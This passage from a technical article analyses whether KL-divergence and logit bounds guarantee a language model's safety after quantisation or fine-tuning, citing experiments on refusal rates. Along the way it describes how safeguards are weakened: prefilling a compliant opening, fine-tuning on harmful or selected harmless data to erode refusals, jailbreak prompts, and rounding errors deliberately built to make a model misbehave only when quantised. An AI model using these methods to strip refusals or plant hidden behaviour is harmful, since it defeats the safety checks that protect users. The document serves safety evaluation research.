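A change of a few percentage points would be unacceptable if the original model almost never produced the harmful reply. Suppose the original chance of that reply is one in a million and the KL divergence over the whole reply is 0.01. Pinsker's inequality would allow the chance to rise to about 7%. Comparing the two probabilities of the event directly gives a smaller maximum.

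Let a = P(A) be the original's chance of a harmful reply and b = Q(A) the changed model's. Then

KL(P||Q) ≥ a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The right-hand side is the KL divergence between two distributions with only two outcomes, harmful and harmless. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, prove the inequality by splitting the full divergence into three parts: the two-outcome divergence, the divergence among harmful replies and the divergence among harmless ones. The last two parts cannot be negative, so the first is a lower bound on the total. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses the same reduction to two outcomes to prove both Pinsker's inequality and Bretagnolle–Huber. Those two inequalities must hold for every value of a, so someone who knows a can get a tighter bound by solving the two-outcome formula for the largest b it permits.

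For a forward KL of 0.01 and a = 10⁻⁶, the largest b is about 1%. Forward KL averages over the original model's replies, almost all of which are harmless. If the changed model moves 1% of its probability from harmless replies to harmful ones, each harmless reply becomes 1% less likely, which adds only ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats to the KL. If a is exactly zero, the limit simplifies to b ≤ 1 − exp(−KL). Lee, Park and colleagues use this form for a model trained to imitate a set of replies from which a filter has removed everything unsafe.

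Reverse KL gives a lower limit because it averages over the changed model's replies:

KL(Q||P) ≥ b ln(b/a) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

If the original model's chance of a harmful reply is one in a million, a reverse KL of 0.01 allows that chance to rise to about 0.16%. Harmful replies are then about 1,600 times as likely as before, so each counts as ln(1,600) ≈ 7.4 nats in the average that defines reverse KL. The following table gives the largest chance that each inequality allows from the same starting point.

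| KL over the whole reply | Pinsker | Two outcomes, forward KL | Two outcomes, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.2% | 0.10% | 0.023% |
| 0.01 | 7.1% | 1.0% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 71% | 63% | 9.5% |

The reverse-KL column is the best of the three, but even a divergence of 0.001 allows the chance of a harmful reply to grow more than 200-fold. Measurements can also underestimate reverse KL. If the changed model gives a harmful reply once in 600 requests, a sample of 200 of its replies will probably include no harmful ones.

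### Limits on the ratio of probabilities

A logit limit that holds in every context also restricts how much more likely each reply can become. With a range of at most S, no token's probability rises by more than a factor of exp(S). Multiplying over n tokens gives

Q(A) ≤ exp(nS) P(A) ≤ exp(2εn) P(A).

For ε = 0.01 and n = 500, the factor is exp(10), or about 22,000. A chance of one in a million could rise to 2.2%, so over 500 tokens this limit is hardly better than the one from forward KL. A reply would reach the limit only if every token in it were among those whose logits rose the most. Such replies are extremely unlikely, and allowing for this gives a far lower factor.

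The mathematics comes from *differential privacy*, a way of publishing results from a dataset without revealing much about any one person in it. Under the definition in *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition* (Durfee and Rogers, 2019), adding or removing one person's data can raise the probability of any set of results by at most a fixed factor plus a small extra probability. *Composition theorems* give the factor and the extra probability for a long series of published results. For language models, the two datasets correspond to the original and changed models, and each published result corresponds to a token.

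The *exponential mechanism*, a standard privacy method, gives each possible result a score and samples with probability proportional to the exponential of the score, which is softmax sampling. Dong, Durfee and Rogers (2019), in *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity*, define the mechanism's privacy by the range of the change in scores, which equals S.

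The proof follows the log-ratio ln(q/p) as the changed model writes a reply.

1. At each token, the expected log-ratio is the reverse KL in that context, which is at most S²/8. Over 500 tokens with S = 0.02, the expected total is at most 0.025.
2. In a given context, the log-ratios of all tokens lie in an interval of length S. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a sum of such steps can stray from its expected value, says that the total exceeds its expected value by more than S√(n ln(1/η)/2) with probability at most η.
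3. For η equal to one in a million, that distance is 1.175. Apart from a one-in-a-million chance, the total log-ratio is therefore at most 1.2, so the reply is at most exp(1.2) ≈ 3.3 times as likely as under the original.

Hence

Q(A) ≤ 3.3 P(A) + 0.000001.

The older general theorem, by Dwork and colleagues, gives a factor of about 13 plus the same one in a million. It assumes only that each log-ratio lies between −S and S, an interval twice as long as softmax allows. Durfee and Rogers noticed the shorter interval, which reduces the factor to 3.6. Dong and colleagues reached 3.3 with a tighter limit on the expected log-ratio. Their result also covers the *adaptive* case, in which each step can depend on earlier results. This case applies to language models because each token changes the context for the next.

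*Rényi divergence* avoids the extra one in a million. For a number α above 1, *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) defines it as

D_α(Q||P) = ln E_P[(Q/P)^α] / (α − 1).

As α approaches 1, this becomes the reverse KL divergence, KL(Q||P). Larger values of α give more weight to the replies whose probability has risen most. *Private and Federated Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) proves that

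Q(A) ≤ (exp(D_α(Q||P)) P(A))^((α − 1)/α).

The variance argument behind the KL bound also shows that D_α is at most αS²/8 for each token. If this holds in every context, the limits for the individual tokens add up to αnS²/8 for the reply. As *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) points out, the resulting limit on Q(A) can fall and then rise again as α increases. Choosing the best α gives

Q(A) ≤ exp(−(√ln(1/P(A)) − √(nε²/2))²),

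provided that nε²/2 is smaller than ln(1/P(A)). For the example, the best α is about 23.5, and a chance of one in a million can rise to at most 3.2 in a million. All the limits in the next table follow from ε = 0.01 and n = 500.

| Method | Highest chance allowed, starting from one in a million |
|---|---|
| Pinsker | 11% |
| Two outcomes, forward KL | 2.5% |
| Product of token ratios | 2.2% |
| Two outcomes, reverse KL | 0.35% |
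| General composition theorem | 14 in a million |
| Composition theorem for softmax | 4.3 in a million |
| Rényi divergence | 3.2 in a million |

The coin example shows that the last figure is close to the best possible. If a reply counts as harmful when it has so many heads that only one in a million replies would have as many, the perturbation makes a harmful reply about three times as likely.

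Much of this advantage disappears for the logit changes found in real systems. When Wu and Xu ran the model in FP16 with the Transformers library, the largest logit change on any of their 500 prompts was 0.126. If 0.126 were a valid ε for all contexts, the Rényi limit for a 300-token reply would be 0.9%, while Pinsker's inequality would give no useful limit. With ε = 0.26, the Rényi limit rises to 75%. The probability ratios for single tokens can also be very large. Among 10,000 tokens that Wu and Xu drew from the version with unfused attention in BF16, at least one was 125 times as likely under the 32-bit reference, and another was a billion times less likely under it.

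### What an average over prompts hides

So far the prompt has been fixed, but a test averages over many prompts. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* that if the mean reply-level KL divergence over those prompts is κ, the average harm rate changes by at most √(κ/2). They apply Pinsker's inequality to each prompt, then use the fact that the mean of a square root is at most the square root of the mean.

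This bound applies to the average harm rate over the same prompts. Suppose that for one prompt in 10,000, the chance of a harmful reply rises from almost zero to 99%. If the model's relative preferences among harmful replies and among harmless replies stay the same, the forward KL for that prompt is ln(1/0.01) = 4.6. This adds less than 0.0005 to the mean KL over all prompts. For replies of 300 tokens, that is about 0.0000015 nats per token, roughly 1/500 of the divergence that Wu and Xu measured from switching to BF16. Latif and colleagues' inequality still holds, because it allows the average harm rate to rise by 1.5 percentage points and the actual rise is 0.01 points.

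The average may describe the risk well enough for ordinary users who send this prompt once in 10,000 requests. But a user who wants a harmful reply will look for such prompts, reuse them and perhaps publish them. If a prompt is k times as common in real use as in the test, it contributes k times as much to the average. For someone who sends only this prompt, k is 10,000 and the harm rate is 99%.

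A random sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of including a prompt this rare, and a sample of about 30,000 has a 95% chance. If the sample includes it, the mean still barely changes, but the maximum rises to 4.6 nats. Even 30,000 randomly chosen prompts may contain nothing like the text an attacker would write, so a sample cannot establish a maximum over all possible prompts.

The conditions of the test matter as much as the wording of the prompts. Latif and colleagues trained a model with a system prompt that told it to refuse harmful requests, then tested it without that prompt. They point out that the small KL divergence recorded during training does not limit the change in the harm rate without the system prompt. Users who run a model on their own computer can also write the first words of a compliant reply and let the model continue, which puts it in a context that the original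 model would almost never have reached.

A limit on the logits that held in every context would cover all these users, even in a long conversation where the user adapts to each answer. The user's messages add nothing to the total KL divergence, as long as the user would respond in the same way to the same text from either model, so only the model's own tokens count towards n. If a user requests 100 replies of 500 tokens and keeps the worst, n is 50,000, and with ε = 0.01 the limit from Pinsker's inequality exceeds 1. The Rényi limit is tighter. If each reply from the original model has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 100 is 0.01% for the original and at most 0.032% for the changed model.

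### Harm that depends on how people use a reply

These limits apply to sets of texts, but a text alone often does not determine whether it will cause harm. An explanation of how companies reset employees' passwords can help a new employee or someone who plans to impersonate one. A judge who sees only the reply must classify it the same way in both cases.

The limits on the chance of a harmful reply also apply to the chance that harm eventually follows, if readers would act the same way on the same text from either model. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states the principle behind this, the *data-processing inequality*, which says that applying the same process to samples from two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Reading a reply and acting on it is one such process.

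But replacing a model often changes who uses it and how. A quantised copy may run on private laptops, where no provider can filter requests or close the accounts of people who misuse it. It may also be cheap enough for someone to generate a million fraudulent messages instead of a thousand. Harm could then rise sharply even if the divergence between the two models' outputs were zero, because a bound on outputs doesn't limit changes in how a model is used.

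### Where the bounds are useful

These bounds have the advantage of applying to every definition of harm at once. Latif and colleagues use three definitions for models that show their reasoning: harm in the final answer alone, harm in either the reasoning or the answer, and harm in the complete output, judged in a single step. They warn that absolute harm rates from different automated judges are not interchangeable. A limit on the KL divergence of the complete output covers all three definitions and any current or future judge. Lee, Park and colleagues prove that total variation also limits the change in the average of any score between 0 and 1, so the limit extends to degrees of harm.

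The limit on the change can be computed without a judge. But the rare-event limits also require the original model's harm rate, and estimating that takes a judge and many replies. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would require checking about three million replies and finding no harmful ones. If ε is valid and sufficiently small, most of that evidence would also apply to the changed model, without checking another three million replies.

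Some logit changes are small enough for a divergence bound to be useful. In 32-bit arithmetic, switching between fused and unfused attention changed the logits by at most 0.00009 on 95% of Wu and Xu's prompts. If no logit changed by more than 0.0001 in any context, the chance of any event in a 500-token reply could change by at most 0.11 percentage points. A one-in-a-million chance could rise by only a relative 1% or so.

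Pinsker's inequality can guarantee that the chance of a harmful reply changes by less than 1 percentage point over 500 tokens only if ε, the limit on the logit change, is below about 0.0009. When weights were quantised to 8 bits, the largest logit change averaged 0.97, roughly a thousand times that limit.

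## What divergence shows about safety after quantisation

Ordinary quantisation changes the logits far too much for the bounds to guarantee that a model stays safe. A low measured KL divergence could still be useful evidence of safety if quantised models with low divergence usually refused the same requests as their originals. Only experiments can establish whether they do, and most of the relevant ones date from 2026.

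### Why KL divergence became a standard measure

Researchers used to judge a quantised model mainly by its accuracy on benchmarks, which can stay almost the same even when many individual answers change. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared models quantised by six methods with their 16-bit originals on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by no more than about 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

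Switches from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel because models are less sure of the answers they get wrong. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-2-70B's best option led the second-best by 0.76 in probability when the answer was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit quantisation method changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Suppose a model with these rates starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000. About 30 of them become wrong, and about 53 of the 400 wrong answers change. If half of those 53 become right, the score falls by less than half a percentage point, even though about 56 answers have switched between right and wrong.

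Perplexity, the exponential of the average likelihood loss, has the same weakness, because a loss on one token can offset a gain on another. KL divergence is never negative at any position, so differences cannot cancel. On MMLU, Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.981 between KL divergence and the share of switched answers. They argued that, because a quantised model is supposed to imitate the original, people should measure its distance from the original as well as its accuracy.

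When many answers switch after quantisation, quantisation is not always the cause. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vicuna-7B scored 52% on a two-option language test both before and after 6-bit quantisation, yet only 29.4% of its answers were right both times, so 45% of the answers switched. But the 8-bit version overlapped with the original just as little. Vicuna's perplexity also jumped from 7.31 to 9.24 at 8 bits, then rose only to 9.35 at 4 bits. This pattern would make sense if the original had been run in different evaluation software from the quantised versions.

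*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* makes the best case for a KL threshold. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of six models and tested them on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, code and retrieval. All the models kept their original accuracy while KL divergence stayed below 0.01. Mathematics and code were the most sensitive to the noise, and retrieval was the most robust.

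For versions close to the original model, accuracy fell roughly linearly as KL divergence grew, so one benchmark run can set a limit on KL divergence for a given model. If a 4-bit version has a KL divergence of 0.05 and keeps 97.5% of the original's accuracy, it loses about 0.5% of that accuracy for each 0.01 of divergence. To keep 99%, a version would need a KL divergence below 0.02.

Such a limit does not carry over to other models. With a 4-bit method called QTIP, Llama-3.1-8B had a KL divergence of 0.017 and kept 97.9% of its accuracy, while Llama-3.3-70B had a higher divergence, 0.024, but kept 99.9%. The noise tests also included no harmful requests, and they used random noise instead of the fixed error of a quantised file. The bounds do not support 0.01 as a safety limit either, because a divergence of that size at every token allows almost any change in the harm rate over a 300-token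 reply.

### Choosing among versions close to the original

People who pick a quantised model usually choose among versions that all work well. The open-source community has published hundreds of quantised versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B alone. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić and colleagues tested whether KL divergence helps with this choice. They ran 28 versions of that model and 41 versions of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model, on benchmarks of coding, instruction following, tool use, mathematics and knowledge. The table gives the rank correlation between KL divergence and the average score, where −1 would mean that a lower divergence always goes with a higher score.

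| Versions compared | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Devstral-Small-2-24B |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 | −0.86 |
| High KL only | −0.80 | −0.94 |
| Low KL only | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| At least 99% of the original's score | −0.07 | −0.23 |

The strong overall correlation comes mainly from heavily compressed versions, which have high divergence and poor scores. Among the 17 Qwen versions with a KL divergence of at most 0.064, the correlation disappeared. Among the 16 Devstral versions at or below 0.027, it was small enough to be due to chance.

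The third row is partly true by construction, because the researchers chose each cut-off so that the correlation below it was not significant. The fourth row avoids this problem, but its versions have nearly equal scores, which leaves little variation for any measure to predict. The groups are also small, so a moderate correlation could have gone unnoticed. All four researchers are affiliated with ByteShape, a company that produced at least one of the tested versions. However, the result held for 14 variants of the measurement, including medians, high percentiles, longer contexts and replies only.

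KL divergence was also a poor guide to which individual problems a version would solve. The researchers computed it separately for each coding problem in five Qwen versions close to the original. It was only 8% to 22% higher on problems that a version failed than on those it solved. For problems that exactly one of two versions had solved, they then picked the version with the lower divergence on that problem. This identified the successful version 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

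### The number of changes and their direction

Nikolić and colleagues explain this by splitting the change in score into two parts. If V answers switch between right and wrong on a test with N questions, and a share f of the switches are improvements, then

change in score = V(2f − 1)/N.

With 60 switches among 1,000 questions, the score stays the same if 30 are improvements and falls by 2 points if only 20 are. KL divergence predicted the number of switches much better than it predicted the share that were improvements. Among the low-KL versions, its rank correlation with the number of switches was 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. Its correlation with the share of improvements was −0.14 for Qwen and −0.41 for Devstral, and neither was significant. Across all versions, that share fell as KL divergence rose, because heavy damage rarely corrects mistakes.

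The same arithmetic applies to refusal, where new refusals can offset lost ones. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* gives refusal rates on 320 harmful requests before and after quantising the KV cache, and the share of the original refusals that turned into compliance. The counts below are calculated from those percentages.

| Model and cache precision | Refusals before | Lost | New | Refusals after |
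|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B, 4 bits | 166 | 22 | 15 | 159 |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 114 | 23 | 16 | 107 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, 4 bits | 120 | 19 | 22 | 123 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3 bits | 209 | 25 | 61 | 245 |

After quantisation, Llama-3.1-8B refused 61 requests it used to comply with and complied with 25 it used to refuse, a net increase of 36 refusals. The total may be what matters for ordinary users, but someone looking for a harmful answer benefits from the 25 lost refusals and can ignore the 61 new ones.

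Pooling results from several models can also hide the direction in which each one changed. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the pooled refusal rate on 250 safe prompts was 18.6% at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. But the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 5.2 in Llama-3.2-1B, and fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7.2 in SmolLM2-360M. At 8 bits, no model's refusal rate changed significantly.

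### Stable text quality with fewer refusals

Some developers skip safety tests on a quantised model if its general text quality holds up. Kadadekar examined this shortcut in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, using 51 combinations of model and format. The six models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and the formats were 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ, and several GGUF formats (the files that llama.cpp uses) with roughly 2 to 8 bits. The study measured text quality with three automatic scores and refusal with a set of plainly harmful requests.

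In nine combinations, the main quality score improved or fell by less than 2 points while refusal fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop in refusal was in the GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points. Seven of the nine were AWQ or GPTQ versions, although the study included only 11 such versions. The main quality score rose with refusal in three models and fell as refusal rose in the other three.

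These results count against text-quality scores, but Kadadekar did not measure KL divergence. KL might have caught some of the failures, because a quality score that rises by 8.5 points after rounding suggests that the replies changed a great deal. Theory only weakly supports this. If the models had sampled at temperature 1, Latif and colleagues' inequality would require a mean KL divergence of at least 2 × 0.68² = 0.92 nats per reply for refusal to fall by 68 points. Over a 100-token reply, that averages 0.009 nats per token, below the 0.01 at which accuracy held in the noise tests.

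The size of the drops depends on how one counts refusals. The range of 12 to 68 points comes from the study's direct refusal score. When a language model, Gemma 3 12B, judged the replies, the largest changes were 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. In one combination, the judge and a simple pattern-matching method differed by 65 points. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 items and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them. Its labels did not change the category of any of the nine combinations. No human checked the labels, so both judges could have made the same mistakes.

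Kadadekar also looked for a warning sign that is easier to measure. The change in the spread of first-token probabilities did not separate the dangerous versions from the others. The variety of refusal openings was more informative, because models that refused less after quantisation tended to begin their remaining refusals in more varied ways. The correlation between growth in variety and change in refusal was −0.78. An index of four such features flagged all nine dangerous versions and one borderline case, and left 23 of the 45 quantised versions unflagged. Kadadekar calibrated the index on the same 45 versions, so it may work less well on others.

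### Opposite changes in two small models

Kaya tested refusal in three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. All three used greedy decoding with a limit of 128 tokens per reply. In the *free start*, the models wrote their entire replies to 400 jailbreak prompts. In the *forced start*, Kaya gave each model the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests, and the model continued from there. A copy of the same model with its refusal behaviour removed had generated those eight tokens. Another language model then judged whether each reply complied with the request.

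Quantising to 8 bits changed many individual results but barely changed the overall compliance rates. The 8-bit versions' likelihood loss on the originals' replies to harmless prompts rose by at most 0.002 nats per token. Yet only 8%, 35% and 7% of their forced-start replies matched the originals' exactly, and the judge's verdict changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of requests. Most of these verdict changes cancelled out, so the compliance rates moved by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, and all three intervals included zero. Repeated runs of two of the originals gave identical text, so the serving software did not cause the differences.

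At 4 bits, two models changed significantly, in opposite directions. After a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%. The verdict changed for 101 requests, 68 towards compliance and 33 away from it. In the free start, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreaks fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. The verdict changed for 67 prompts, 54 away from compliance and 13 towards it. Neither model changed significantly in the other setting, and Qwen3-4B did not change significantly in either.

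The size of the Qwen2.5-3B result is uncertain. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of forced-start replies by hand without knowing which model version wrote which reply. The increase was 19.4 points by these labels, with an interval from 6 to 33, but 6.2 points by the judge's. Many replies reached the 128-token limit just after they began to comply. Kaya tended to count these as harmful, while the judge usually did so only if they contained the harmful content itself.

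The 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, though it refused plain harmless requests about as often as before. The model therefore did not become better at recognising harm. This comparison was exploratory, and Kaya did not correct it for the number of tests.

### Rounding errors of the same size

The size of the weight change alone could explain why the two models changed. To test this, Kaya built the versions of both models with reversed, shuffled and Gaussian errors, and also halved and doubled the real error. The table gives the rise in likelihood loss and the change in compliance for these versions and for several real formats, including MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format.

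| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, rise in loss (nats per token) | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, rise in loss (nats per token) | Llama-3.2-3B, free start (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.000 | +0.7 | 0.000 | −1.3 |
| 4 bits | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| Error halved | 0.033 | +2.7 | 0.005 | −5.8 |
| Error doubled | 0.855 | +10.7 | 0.224 | −17.8 |
| Error reversed | 0.131 | −3.0 | 0.061 | +3.7 |
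| Shuffled or Gaussian, mean of six | 0.164 | +0.4 | 0.066 | −1.1 |
| AWQ | 0.080 | +4.8 | 0.032 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | failed | – | 0.043 | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 0.265 | −0.7 | 0.069 | −16.0 |

The rise in loss poorly predicts the change in compliance. MXFP4 raised Qwen2.5-3B's loss more than any other real format in the table, but it barely changed compliance. Llama-3.2-3B's loss rose much less at 4 bits than Qwen2.5-3B's, but its compliance changed more. The shuffled and Gaussian versions had losses similar to or higher than the real 4-bit versions, but their average effects on compliance were near zero.

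Reversing the error gave a similar KL divergence but an opposite change in compliance, as the formulas for small perturbations predict. Neither reversed version differed significantly from its original, but both differed clearly from the real 4-bit version. Half of that difference was 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 7.0 for Llama-3.2-3B.

The halved error is more worrying for anyone who relies on a small divergence. Halving a small perturbation roughly halves its effect on compliance but divides KL divergence by four. In Llama-3.2-3B, the halved error raised the loss by only 0.005 nats per token, about half a per cent in perplexity, but still lowered compliance by 5.8 points, more than half the effect of the full error. If the pattern continued, a quarter of the error would raise the loss by about 0.001 and still change compliance by two or three points. Here the model refused more often, but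 a perturbation of the opposite sign could make it comply more often and be just as hard to detect.

Kaya concludes that the direction of each change depends on the particular rounding error. The evidence for this is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B. In the Llama model, the three shuffled versions lowered compliance by an average of 4.8 points, about half the real effect, while the three Gaussian versions raised it by 2.5. Six random versions are too few to show how much such effects typically vary. Someone can also deliberately construct rounding errors so that a model behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once quantised.

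Measurements inside the models were not reliable predictors either. Earlier research found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in their internal vectors. The 4-bit error moved Qwen2.5-3B along this direction by −0.80, towards compliance. But one Gaussian version moved it by −0.66 and MXFP4 by −0.61, and neither significantly increased compliance. Kadadekar found that the direction itself hardly changed in any AWQ or GPTQ version, including those that lost most of their refusals.

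### Why these results do not contradict the bounds

A rise in loss of only 0.005 nats per token is consistent with a 5.8-point change in compliance, because KL divergence adds up over a reply. If the KL divergence were also 0.005 nats per token, it would total 0.64 nats over a 128-token reply. Pinsker's inequality would then allow the chance of compliance to change by up to 57 points, about ten times the measured change.

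The 0.005 probably understates the KL divergence as well. Kaya measured the loss on greedy replies, so it is a biased estimate. Reversing the error roughly reverses the bias, so the mean of the losses under the original and reversed errors is a better estimate. For Llama-3.2-3B the two losses are 0.038 and 0.061, which suggests a KL divergence of about 0.05 for the full error and about 0.012 for half the error.

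Kaya measured the loss on replies to 200 harmless prompts but measured compliance on jailbreaks. The bounds apply only to the prompts used to measure the divergence, so even an exact KL divergence on the harmless prompts would not have bounded the change in compliance on jailbreaks.

The bounds for sampling at temperature 1 also don't cover greedy decoding, because a tiny perturbation can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Kaya sampled some replies but used them mainly to study how stable the verdicts were, so it is unclear how much of Llama-3.2-3B's change would remain with sampling.

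A fairer test of KL divergence would measure it on the prompts where behaviour matters. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) comes close, though it studies gender bias rather than refusal. It compares models with their 4-bit versions and reports the KL divergence between their answers. For Kev, the divergence was only 0.005, but one bias measure fell from 57% to 44%. For granite, the divergence was larger, at 0.017, but the same measure fell only from 82% to 81%.

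At an average divergence of 0.005, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in sampled answers to 5 points, but the bias measure changed by 13. The measure must therefore depend on which answer ranks first, or cover requests with above-average divergence. In either case, someone who looked only at the average KL would have misidentified which model to worry about.

None of these studies measured KL divergence on the first tokens of replies to harmful requests and compared it with changes in refusal. That measurement might track those changes better than an average over harmless text. Researchers would still need to check whether refusal had become more or less likely, for example from the probabilities of tokens that open a refusal.

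### Where the studies disagree about formats

Studies of AWQ and GPTQ conflict even when they quantise the same original model. Kadadekar found that Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 22.7 percentage points with AWQ and 20.9 with GPTQ. In Kaya's free start, the model's AWQ version showed no significant change, and its GPTQ version complied 5.2 percentage points less often.

Several differences could explain this. Kadadekar used plainly harmful requests, while Kaya used jailbreaks. They also used different software and different ways of identifying refusals. Because AWQ and GPTQ depend on sample text, two files with the same label can contain different errors. The software can also fail outright: Kaya excluded a GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-3B whose loss was 9.3 nats per token above the original's.

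In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), simple 4-bit rounding increased both deception and the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled, whereas AWQ did more damage to instruction following. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that as precision fell, refusal stayed intact but bias in open-ended answers grew. Its explanation is that safety training gives refusals of openly harmful requests wide margins, which rounding error rarely overcomes. This fits models that firmly refuse such requests, but not the small models in Kadadekar's study that stopped refusing them.

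The evidence on Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit GGUF format, is more consistent. According to the judge, the format changed refusal by at most 2.7 points in any of the six models Kadadekar tested. Kaya found no significant change in the two models tested, with estimates of −1.2 points for Qwen2.5-3B and +2.5 for Llama-3.2-3B. Q4_K_M uses 5.0 bits per weight, slightly more than AWQ and GPTQ. The extra bits do not explain the result for Qwen2.5-3B, because another format with 5.0 bits raised that model's compliance by 4.1 points.

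Q4_K_M still changed the verdict on 15.8% of requests for Qwen2.5-3B and 11.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, with nearly as many changes in one direction as in the other. One of the six Q4_K_M versions failed Kadadekar's checks. The Kev model whose bias measure moved by 13 points was also in this format.

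## What divergence shows about safety after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the weights to make particular replies more likely, whereas rounding errors are unrelated to what a reply means and can make refusals either more or less likely. The formulas that connect logits, KL divergence and harm apply to both. But there is usually no known limit on how much fine-tuning has changed a model's logits, and the change can be much larger than the one from rounding.

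### How training moves the logits

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with desired replies, and the loss on each reply token is the negative logarithm of its probability p. A small training step down the slope of this loss raises the desired token's logit in proportion to 1 − p and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability.

In the running example, the original model refuses with probability 0.9. A training example that complies pushes the two logits towards compliance with a strength of 0.9, while one that refuses pushes them back with a strength of 0.1. Balancing one compliant example therefore takes nine refusals, or 999 if the model complies with probability 0.001. Real training changes weights rather than individual logits, so a change learned from one prompt also spreads to others.

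The resulting changes can be very large. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on PureBad, a dataset containing only harmful examples. The share of safe replies on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 90.2% to 3.3%. If one sampled token had determined whether each reply was safe, the limit on odds implies that the range of the logit change was at least 5.6 on some prompts. For comparison, the range after 8-bit rounding averaged at most about 1.9 in Wu and Xu's measurements.

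Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeCOMM*, fine-tuned chat models on questions and answers about telecommunications. They then tested the models on TeleHarm, a set of 125 harmful requests about telecom networks. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies to 2.3% of the requests. This rose to 28.0% after fine-tuning on one dataset of 600,000 examples, and to 14.0% after fine-tuning on another with only 80.

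The choice of examples can even reverse the direction of the effect. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a "compliance direction" as the average difference between the internal vectors a model computes for compliant replies to harmful requests and those it computes for refusals. It then scores ordinary training examples by how far each would move the model along this direction. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to the requests in DirectHarm4 after training on 1,000 examples from Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions and replies.

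| Training examples from Dolly | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.0% |
| 1,000 with the lowest scores | 3.3% |
| 1,000 at random | 21.5% |
| 1,000 with the highest scores | 84.8% |

The training settings were the same each time, so the difference comes from the data. After fine-tuning on harmless data, harmful and harmless prompts still produced clearly separate internal vectors in Llama-3-8B, but the vectors for harmful prompts had moved towards compliance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such training makes the model more compliant in general without removing its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

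### How a KL penalty works

Developers who want a model to learn something new without drifting too far often add a *KL penalty* to the training objective. Latif and colleagues describe one in detail. They used it with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, in an attempt to make the reasoning model VibeThinker-3B safer. Training repeats these steps:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference.
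2. For each prompt, sample eight replies from the model in training and have a judge model score each one from 0 to 1.
3. Compare each score with the average of the eight. Training will make replies above the average more probable and replies below it less probable.
4. At each token of each reply, compute r, the logarithm of the reference's probability minus the logarithm of the current model's. The penalty is exp(r) − 1 − r, the same estimator as before, now for reverse KL.
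5. Multiply the average penalty by a constant β, here 0.04, subtract it from the reward part of the objective, and update the weights.

Such a penalty discourages divergence but sets no fixed limit on it. In a simplified version, training maximises the average reward minus β times the reverse KL divergence of the whole reply. The optimal model's probability for each reply is the original model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. This is the softmax formula again, with reward/β in place of the logit perturbation. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the range S is 1/β, so β = 0.04 gives a range of 25 and allows a KL divergence of up to 25 nats per reply.

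A strong enough penalty would give a real guarantee, but it would prevent most learning. To keep the change in any event's probability below 10 percentage points, tanh(S/4) must be below 0.1, which requires a β of about 2.5. By the same bound, the average reward could then rise by at most 0.1.

For small changes to the weights, Latif and colleagues write the divergence as

KL ≈ ½ uᵀFu,

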